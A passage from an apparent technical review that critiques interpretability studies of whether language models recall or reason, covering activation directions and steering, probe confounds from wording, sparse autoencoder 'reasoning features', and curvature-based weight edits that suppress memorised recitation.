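| MMLU-Pro, memory | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

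Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and never fell, but the median gain was only 2.2 percentage points. Most of the large gains were on MMLU-Pro.

Hong and colleagues did not try random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on this particular direction. The intervention might, for instance, raise accuracy just by making a base model more likely to state its answer in the expected form or finish within the 200-token limit. Tuning α on similar questions would favor values that raise accuracy, whatever the reason.

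This control matters even more for another of their experiments. They collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose projections had the wrong sign for their GPT-4o scores. When they pushed the projections towards the side that matched the scores, Llama got 21% of the questions right. But accuracy could only rise from zero, and switching every answer at random to one of the other nine options would get about 11% right.

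One of the corrected questions asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. Llama at first divided the speed by four, which Hong and colleagues call "overthinking". After a push towards recall, it explained that the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency and concluded that the speed would stay the same. That answer applies a general fact to a particular case, so it looks at least as much like inference as the first answer.

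Their most interesting result compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. Pushing the models towards recall reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a very small push slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Pushing towards recall also steadily improved accuracy on the memory questions in MMLU-Pro, so it didn't simply damage the models.

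Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly remembered the answers. Their comparison of GSM8K with the new versions is the only one they make between questions of nearly the same kind, so it gives much more direct evidence of how models answer than their other comparisons do. But they didn't establish which GSM8K problems a model had memorised. The new versions may also be harder, in which case the same disturbance could cause more mistakes.

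### What the wording gives away

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how well the wording alone separates the two kinds of question. In a first comparison, between mathematics problems and PopQA questions, the length of the question was enough for an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then drew on two more datasets and selected 400 questions, half of each kind, with similar lengths. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, were:

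| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 0.991 |
| Position along one direction in the activations | 1.00 |
| All 1,024 activation values at one layer | 1.00 |

The second classifier only counted words, giving rare ones more weight, and had no access to the model. It scored 0.991, so the activations could add very little, though the direction did slightly better. The direction also reached about 0.992 after the first of 28 layers, when the model had hardly begun to process the question. The simplest explanation is that the direction mostly reflects vocabulary and topic. The same objection applies to individual features that are active on reasoning text.

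Nabi accepts that wording remains a serious confound, but argues that the distinction is roughly one-dimensional because a single direction did as well as all 1,024 values. Both scored 1.00, so the comparison can't show whether the other dimensions contain anything useful.

### A control that removed the answer

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, but their main experiment does not support it. They compared deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations), and did not study recall. Each type of reasoning had 250 questions, taken from its own dataset. At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

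They then used regression to remove the influence of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

However, all the deductive questions came from one dataset, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third. Removing the effect of the dataset therefore also removed the effect of reasoning type. Suppose a reasoning signal averaged 10 for deduction, 20 for induction and 30 for abduction. The regression in effect subtracts each dataset's average from the values for its questions, so all three groups then average about 0. The probe relied on differences between these averages, so its accuracy had to fall to about chance whether the original signal came from reasoning or format.

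Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal. They leave for future work a milder version that would regress out only the number of options and the length, not the dataset. A probe distinguished deduction from induction almost perfectly even though both datasets had four options, so the number of options can't explain everything. Sahoo and colleagues also report that the number of options alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy. But only the abductive questions had two options, so a classifier that used that difference properly should have reached about 67%.

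The study does show that using a separate dataset for each type of reasoning makes it impossible to tell what a probe has detected. This criticism applies to part of Hong and colleagues' work, but less strongly, because they also compared questions within MMLU-Pro.

Sahoo and colleagues included random directions in their steering test. They pushed the model's activations from one type of reasoning towards another on questions it had answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

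The test used at most 15 questions, so the difference was only about one answer, and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The more informative result is that pushes in random directions corrected almost a third of the wrong answers. Guessing would succeed more often on these questions than on MMLU-Pro because they had fewer options, but the result still shows why Hong and colleagues' 21% needs a comparison with random directions.

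### How early a probe succeeds

Retrieval and reasoning might also differ in how many layers they need. If a model looks up facts in early layers and works through problems in later ones, information about its answer should appear at different depths in the two cases. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found such a difference in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

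They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They then trained probes at 21 depths to predict, from activations at the end of the question, whether that difference would be above or below the median. They defined the *onset* as the first depth where the probe AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth.

The average onset was 6.8% of the way through the model for factual retrieval and 28.1% for reasoning. But the probes predicted how consistent the answers would be, not whether the model would retrieve or reason, or whether its answers would be correct.

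Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier that counted the words in the prompt. At the onset, it matched or beat the probe in 9 of the 11 combinations of model and retrieval dataset, and in 4 of the 13 for reasoning. Setting its scores beside the onsets suggests a simpler explanation for the gap:

| Dataset | Onset in each combination (% of depth) | AUROC from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 5 in all seven | 0.79 to 0.89 |
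| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| MATH, easiest levels | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| MATH, hardest levels | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 0.65 to 0.74 |

The onset seems to depend on how predictive the wording is. In all 11 combinations where word counts scored above 0.72, including two for reasoning, the probe succeeded at 5% depth. In the six where word counts scored below 0.65, the onset was between 15% and 60%. The hardest mathematics problems had almost the same onsets as the factual questions, which is difficult to explain if the onset marks when the model finishes reasoning.

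Later layers did contain information beyond the wording. In every retrieval combination, the probe at its best depth outperformed the word counts, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81, though choosing the best of 21 depths inflates its score. The probes also outperformed the word counts at the onset in all four GSM8K combinations. This is reasonable evidence that the models had computed something relevant to those problems by then, but not that they had computed the answer.

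The difference in onset is also less secure than it appears from the averages. Ghosh and colleagues had planned to use five depths, which gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points (p = 0.052 in a permutation test). After seeing that result, they designed a version with 21 depths, which gave a gap of 21.3 points (p = 0.004). Without GSM8K, the gap in that version falls to 12.6 points.

### Whether the direction survives training

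Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a direction like Hong and colleagues' to train models. They computed it once, before reinforcement learning. During training, they gave extra reward for responses on the reasoning side that differed from one another, and reduced the reward for responses on the memory side that were far from those on the reasoning side.

With this method, Qwen3-4B solved 18.3% of problems at the first attempt on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 10.4% after standard reinforcement learning and 15.6% with the best competing method. Xia and colleagues also found that removing any one part of their method reduced accuracy. But they did not replace the direction with a random one in any of these tests, so the gain might come from dividing responses into groups and rewarding variety within one of them.

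Xia and colleagues also report that more responses fell on the reasoning side after training. This is weak evidence that the models reasoned more, because the training rewarded responses for falling on that side. After training, 60% of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's responses to the AIME problems still counted as memory-based, although it solved only 7.3% of the problems on the first attempt. The model was probably not mostly recalling solutions to problems it couldn't solve. The cut-off may explain this result. Xia and colleagues put it at a projection of zero, but the natural boundary is halfway between the two groups. For example, if memory questions had an average projection of 10 and reasoning questions 30, a cut-off at zero would classify nearly everything as reasoning.

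A direction computed before training is useful afterwards only if it still separates the two groups. Xia and colleagues recomputed their direction during training and found that it had turned by only 5.75° in the smaller model and 4.86° in the larger one. In the smaller model, the original direction classified 92.6% of examples correctly before training and 92.4% after.

Nabi found a much larger change when comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63°, and fell as low as 0.17. Directions taken from trained probes gave a similar average, 0.445. A new probe still separated the two kinds of question perfectly.

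Two ways of computing the direction in the same model gave results with an average similarity of 0.85, so the choice of method doesn't account for a turn this large. Xia and colleagues did measure the stability of the direction, although Nabi says they assumed it without testing. The two results may be compatible. Xia and colleagues looked at the final layer in their own training runs, which used a low learning rate. Nabi averaged over all 28 layers and had no control over how the public version was trained.

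The activations in Nabi's comparison had also changed a great deal overall. At the last layer, the average similarity between the two models' activations on the same question was only 0.49. Nabi didn't check how far unrelated directions had turned, so the change may have little to do with reasoning or recall.

Nabi also didn't test whether the old direction still worked in the new model. With a cosine of 0.453, the distance between the two groups' averages along the old direction would be about 45% of the full distance. That could still be enough to separate the groups if each one is tightly clustered. A direction used as a detector is therefore worth rechecking after further training, even though it may still work.

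### The kind of question and the way of answering

A pupil who sees 12 × 12 recognises a multiplication problem, whether they then work out 144 or remember it. Similarly, a model could represent that a question is mathematical and still answer it from memory. A model can also use inference to answer a question that reads like trivia. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" partly by first identifying the state as Texas.

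There is strong evidence that models represent the kind of question they are asked, though this is not surprising, since the kind of question can largely be identified from word counts. The evidence that the direction shows how the model answers is much weaker, consisting mainly of steering results without random controls and the comparison between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic.

The kind of question may affect how a model answers it. For example, pushing activations towards "mathematics problem" might make the model write out its working more carefully. That would explain better scores on reasoning questions, but the direction still couldn't be used to tell whether the model had recalled a particular answer.

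Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the second claim. They trained models to add four numbers, but to give a meaningless code instead of the sum whenever the last two numbers formed one of ten memorised pairs, such as 91 and 497. They stopped training while the models still gave the code for some of these questions and the correct sum for others. Swapping the first two numbers, which affects neither the sum nor the memorised pair, sometimes switched a model from one answer to the other. Classifiers could predict the type of answer much more accurately from later layers than from early ones.

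A classifier can't succeed at this by recognising the kind of question. But it may be detecting whether the model is about to write the code or the sum, since these are different answers. A better experiment would have the model give the same answer in both cases.

Huang and colleagues could also change the behaviour by shifting selected neurons in Llama 3.2 3B. This replaced the code with the sum in 92% of cases, and the sum with the code in 67%. In follow-up tests, random shifts never produced either answer, but they apparently broke the model altogether, which makes them a poor control.

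The neurons also transferred badly between tasks. In the second task, the model had to work out a colour from the prompt when training had linked the person's name to other colours. Neurons selected on that task switched the arithmetic model from the code to the sum in only 15% of cases. Neurons selected on arithmetic transferred better to the colour task, where they succeeded 66% of the time towards inference but 23% towards recall. If a single direction controlled both tasks, the neurons should have transferred well from each task to the other.

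### An experiment that could tell them apart

A probe trained to separate two sets of questions will use any difference between them, as Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability*. A comparison of two copies of a model on the same questions, where only one copy has memorised the answers, would therefore need random assignment. Researchers would divide one pool of questions at random, add half to the training data and keep the rest out. Random assignment is the only exact safeguard among the designs Braun considers. Braun leaves open whether models have a "familiarity direction" at all.

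Some suitable models already exist. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation in matched pairs of models with one or eight billion weights. They trained both models in a pair on the same text, but for one model they inserted test questions, including some from PopQA and MMLU. They randomly assigned how often each question appeared, from never to 256 times.

However, many of these questions ask for facts. A model that hasn't memorised the answer may have to guess it rather than infer it. The experiment needs questions that both copies can work out, such as newly written word problems with small numbers.

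Researchers could divide these problems at random into three groups. One copy of the model, A, would repeatedly see the first group with answers and the second group without them. It would never see the third group. The other copy, B, would see none of the problems. The researchers would then compute Hong and colleagues' direction separately in each copy, from unrelated questions, and measure each problem's projection *s* before the model starts its answer. The effect of memorising the answers would be:

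D = [s_A(memorised) − s_B(memorised)] − [s_A(unseen) − s_B(unseen)]

The second bracket removes general differences between the copies. Suppose the average projection in copy B is 8 for both groups, and in copy A it is 3 for memorised problems and 7 for unseen ones. Then D is (3 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −4, a clear shift towards recall. If the direction represents only the kind of question, D should be close to zero. Word counts can't explain a shift, since both copies receive the same problems. Different answers can't explain it either if the analysis includes only problems that both copies get right.

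Copy A saw the second group of problems without answers. If these problems shifted as much as the memorised ones, the direction would be detecting familiar text rather than the recall of an answer.

The researchers would also need to check that copy A recalls the answers. They could change a number in each memorised problem and see whether copy A still gives the old answer. Even if it does, it might be reasoning as well as recalling, like the networks in *Reason to Rote*, which gave the correct answer when their memory of the wrong one failed. A small value of D would therefore be hard to interpret without a causal test.

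The researchers could use the altered problems for that test by pushing copy A's activations towards the reasoning side when it gives the old answer. If the direction controls how the model answers, the output should change to the new correct answer, and equally large pushes in random directions should produce that answer much less often. If random directions work equally well, the push probably disrupts the memory of the old answer and lets a calculation that was already running determine the output.

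## Features that fire on reasoning text

Hong and colleagues needed two labelled sets of questions to compute their direction. A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions in a model's activations without labels. Researchers then decide what each direction represents, usually by reading the passages where it is most active. Several groups have found "reasoning features" this way, and amplifying some of them has raised test scores.

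Written reasoning is full of phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so even a feature that responds only to such phrases would be much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

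The function σ replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction dᵢ, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each activation with only a few features.

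In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained to write long chains of thought. The autoencoder converted 4,096 activation values into 65,536 features, of which about 85 were active at a time. These accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as linear probes without known labels. The comparison is useful because a feature, like a probe, can reflect wording.

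### Choosing features by their words

Galichin and colleagues first looked for words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often in its reasoning than reference solutions to the same problems do. They settled on ten that suggest uncertainty, exploration or reflection, the kind of language they illustrate with "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however". They then gave every feature a score:

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

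A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The researchers inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

This method can't show that a feature responds to anything more than words, because it selects features using words. Other groups compare whole texts, choosing features that are more active on written reasoning than on direct answers or ordinary prose. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to discover reasoning behaviours without specifying them in advance, and *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) looks for features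 tied to particular strategies.

### What steering changed

Galichin and colleagues steered the model by adding one feature's direction to its activations at twice the feature's highest recorded strength. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote among four answers, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
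|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2 percentage points alongside reasoning that was 20.5% longer. Both figures are for MATH-500, but feature 4395 produced the gain and feature 16778 produced the extra length. The largest improvement, on AIME, came from feature 61104, which made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so that improvement amounts to four more correct answers. The researchers had picked most of these features for their good results on MATH-500, which inflates the gains on that test.

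Length is a poor measure of reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that suppressing the most active features in a similar model made its continuations longer, with more remarks about its own thinking but less information.

The table compares steering only with no steering. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) adds a random control for the same model and layer. Without steering, the model solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems. Amplifying a feature chosen by ReasonScore raised this by 3.9 percentage points, and amplifying a random fifth of all the features together raised it by 3.6. These interventions are very different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the gain may not depend on choosing features related to reasoning.

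One result from Galichin and colleagues is harder to attribute to common words. They trained another sparse autoencoder on the original Llama model and found no close match for any of the 46 features. Training it further on reasoning text produced matches for only 4%. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% had a match, depending on the order of training. Reasoning training seems to change how the model represents such text. But the 46 features originally came from the reasoning model and largely from reasoning text, so that combination was the most likely to produce matches. They also acknowledge that a feature could count as missing if its direction had only rotated.

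### Inserting a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It does not become active on non-reasoning text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
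- It stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

To find candidates that met the first criterion, they compared reasoning about mathematics or general questions with ordinary web text. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and usually took the top 100.

They then inserted a few words into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. For a feature that was most active on "wait", for example, they might insert "wait" and two of its other strongest tokens. They tried eight methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them and adding short phrases, and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect. They counted a d of at least 0.8 as a large effect and anything from 0.2 upwards as some effect. These are some of the results:

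| Model | Reasoning text | Large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 46% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General questions | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | General questions | 1% | 43% |

The inserted tokens activated 43% to 96% of the candidate features across 22 combinations of model, layer, text and ranking method. The abstract gives the range as 45% to 90%, but that covers only the 14 main combinations. These percentages include features with weak effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.56, so the altered passages would be barely distinguishable from the originals. A d of 0.8 is equivalent to about 0.71.

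The candidate features didn't separate reasoning from ordinary text very sharply. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main combinations. Inserting a few tokens often had about as much effect as real reasoning, with an average effect between 0.52 and 1.47.

The comparison was with unaltered text rather than text with random extra words, so the disruption from adding words may account for part of the effect. A word like "wait" is also evidence that someone is about to reconsider, so even a good detector of reconsidering might respond to it a little. Large effects are therefore stronger evidence than small ones against the claim that a feature detects reasoning.

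### Paraphrases that silence a feature

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine the features that had passed the insertion test. For each feature, they had it guess what pattern the feature detected, then write ordinary text containing the pattern and paraphrases of reasoning without it. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three counterexamples of each kind.

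One feature was highly active on a passage that begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and works out how many of Jane's seven stickers remain after she gives away four. It was inactive on a paraphrase that explained the same subtraction without "I need to". The feature was also active on a passage about someone who "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans".

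In the main experiments, none of the 248 features met all three criteria. The same was true of the features examined in three further models and with two other ranking methods.

This is strong evidence against the idea that these features represent reasoning in general, regardless of wording. But some of the "non-reasoning" counterexamples seem to involve reasoning. In one, the speaker needs to determine whether a car's tyres are properly inflated and decides to look for the recommended pressure on the door label. A feature for planning what to do next should be active there. It could also reasonably be inactive on the paraphrase about Jane's stickers, which presents a finished explanation without anyone deciding what to do.

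Three failures found through a deliberate search are also weak evidence of how often a feature would fail on everyday text. Anyone who wanted a practical detector would need to know that error rate.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three features. In the abstract, they describe the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all, which is not evidence about what the features represent.

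### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why a sparse autoencoder might keep a cue word and lose the reasoning around it. They suppose that an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is a single direction that represents a cue such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector g represents the content of the reasoning and varies from passage to passage. It is spread at random over *n* other directions, and *b* sets its overall size.

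The autoencoder has to choose a coefficient *z* for each direction. If the activation has the value *x* along that direction, the best choice minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution is to move *x* towards zero by λ/2, or all the way to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. Each direction therefore loses up to λ/2, which has little effect on one large value but can remove most or all of many small ones.

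Suppose that λ is 0.4, so the charge is 0.2, and that *a* and *b* are both 1. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size. If the content were spread evenly over 25 directions, it would have a size of 0.2 along each (because 25 × 0.2² = 1), and the charge would remove all of it. With a random spread, a few values exceed 0.2 and partly survive. Measured by squared size, the average share that remains is:

| Directions the content varies over | Cue kept | Content kept |
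|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 72% |
| 25 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.2% |

The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the content that survives:

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

This limit falls exponentially as *n* grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest features.

The conclusion depends heavily on how Ma and colleagues model reasoning. In their model, the content g averages zero in every direction, so different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If the reasoning itself also shared a direction, the autoencoder would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore can't establish that no such direction exists. A real autoencoder also learns its own directions and could assign one to a common combination. Ma and colleagues accept that the model is simplified and present it as motivation for their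 experiments.

### What a search of single features can miss

Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and tested only those that stood out when they compared two kinds of text. They accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* favours the first possibility. It found that suppressing the most active features disrupted both the reasoning and the answer's layout. The paper attributes reasoning to coordinated features, not a separate module.

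The tests also don't show whether the 46 features from Galichin and colleagues are genuine reasoning features. Ma and colleagues used the same sparse autoencoder but ranked its features differently, so they may not have tested those 46.

A feature can also take part in inference without being a "reasoning feature". Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature would fail the first criterion because it is inactive on most reasoning, but replacing it changed the model's answer in a predictable way. Inference might consist entirely of such specific steps, with no feature common to all of them.

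### Measuring how much context a feature uses

Lin and colleagues repeated the insertion test and compared the results with a measure that needs no second language model. They calculated how sensitive a feature's activation is to a small change in each of up to 128 tokens, then converted these sensitivities into shares p(t) that add up to 1. The feature's *nonlocality* is the entropy of these shares:

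H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

H is 0 bits when one token has all the influence and 3 bits when eight tokens have equal influence. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored about 1 bit, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5 bits.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, features that responded strongly to inserted tokens had lower nonlocality than those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84 depending on the layer. This supports Ma and colleagues' distinction, but the averages at layer 19 were close, at 4.38 and 4.68 bits. Those values are equivalent to drawing equally on about 21 and 26 tokens, so even the "token-driven" features usually depended on more than one word. High nonlocality doesn't imply reasoning, since a feature for the topic of a paragraph would also draw on many tokens.

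### Features for whole passages

Some researchers have responded to the problem by changing what the autoencoder describes. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses one set of features for each step of a chain of thought. Its decoder can also use the preceding text, so the features need to capture only what the step adds.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before splitting them into features. In a 64-token passage, the activation at the word "wait" therefore makes up only 1/64 of the average. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they chose the feature that best detected it, fixed the detection threshold, and then tested the feature on passages rewritten without the usual cue words. For example, backtracking can be expressed without "wait" as "The route is blocked;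 let's return and try another."

The passage-level feature detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages, while features from two ordinary token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. The passage-level feature also mostly did not fire on passages that kept the cue words but contained no backtracking. On the original passages, a token-level method had the highest detection rate, as one would expect if it relied on the cue words.

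This is the best evidence so far that a single feature can detect one kind of reasoning even when the wording changes, although it missed a third of the passages. But Wang and colleagues measured the feature on text that the model was reading, and did not test whether it plays any part when the model changes its own approach to a problem. The feature may represent the idea of a changed plan, which can appear in a story as well as in a proof.

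## Recitation, factual recall and reasoning in the weights

Projections and features describe a model's activations on a particular text, but researchers can also look for memorisation in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the weights of OLMo-2 7B that seemed to matter for only a few texts. The model almost stopped reciting its training text but did about as well as before on many logic problems. It also became much worse at arithmetic, and this decline is harder to interpret.

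### Curvature on one text and on many

*Loss curvature* measures how fast a model's error grows when its weights change slightly. Near a low point of the loss, moving the weights a small distance δ in some direction raises the loss by about ½cδ², where *c* is the curvature in that direction. If δ is 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01 and a curvature of 100 raises it by 0.5.

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a slight change to the relevant weights can spoil the exact match. When curvature is averaged over many texts, memorisation is instead associated with low curvature. Suppose one direction in the weights helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 on each of 1,000 texts, so its average is 2. Another direction only helps to recite a software licence. It has a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on the other 999, so its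 average is 0.1.

Calculating curvature exactly means considering every pair of weights, which is impossible for a large model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). A weight matrix W in an MLP layer turns an incoming vector *a* into the output W*a*. The gradient *g* records how quickly the loss changes with each output value. One can split W into components that each read from one input direction *v* and write to one output direction *u*. K-FAC estimates the curvature of such a component as

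curvature ≈ average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)²

The first average measures how much the loss depends on the output direction, and the second measures how strongly texts activate the input direction. If either is close to zero, the component looks flat. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table of curvatures has 10¹² entries, while K-FAC needs only two tables of a million entries each. But K-FAC can misestimate the curvature of a component whose output matters mainly on the few texts that activate it.

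### Removing the flat components

The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They kept just enough of the most curved components to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. This can remove most of a matrix. For example, if four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, the first makes up 60% of the total, so the other three are set to zero.

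They edited two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25. K-FAC doesn't require knowing which texts the model has memorised, but they used memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

The clearest test used an image classifier, because the researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels and so knew what it had to memorise. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier could apparently recognise many of the mislabelled images before the edit, much as the networks in *Reason to Rote* computed correct sums before overriding them.

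The researchers collected training passages that OLMo-2 7B could continue word for word for 48 tokens. After the edit, it could do so for only 3.4% of them, and its completion rate on a set of famous quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A single wrong token counts as a failure, but even on a looser test that required about three quarters of the text to match, the model succeeded on only 8.8% of the training passages.

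It is less clear that curvature was essential. The researchers also tried singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix without using curvature. It reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, and damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text about as much as the curvature method did. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a model with one billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature method and 39.6% after the simpler one.

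### Logic, facts and arithmetic

The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. The last column gives the range across the tests that Merullo and colleagues used to summarise each ability:

| Ability | Example, accuracy before and after | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Boolean expressions, 76.4% → 81.2% | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page, 76.0% → 72.0% | 93–99% |
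| Questions from memory | TriviaQA alone, 78.0% → 64.8% | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K, 67.5% → 44.7% | 66–74% |
| Recitation | Training passages, 99.9% → 3.4% | 3–16% |

The two TriviaQA results are the most useful comparison because they involve the same kind of trivia question, with and without a source to read. The model kept 95% of its accuracy when the prompt contained the answer and 83% when it had to recall the answer. Different subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

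The figures for logic are harder to interpret, because a model can keep much of its accuracy by guessing. On a test of formal fallacies, accuracy fell from 54% to 52%, so the model kept 96% of it. Random guessing would have kept 93%, because the only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid". The result for Boolean expressions is more convincing, since the model was well above chance both before and after. The ranges also leave out some larger losses. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so the model kept 40%.

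One GSM8K problem shows how narrow the damage to arithmetic can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps, including both multiplications, but gave the total as 220, so only the final addition was wrong. Some of its other mistakes were less clear-cut.

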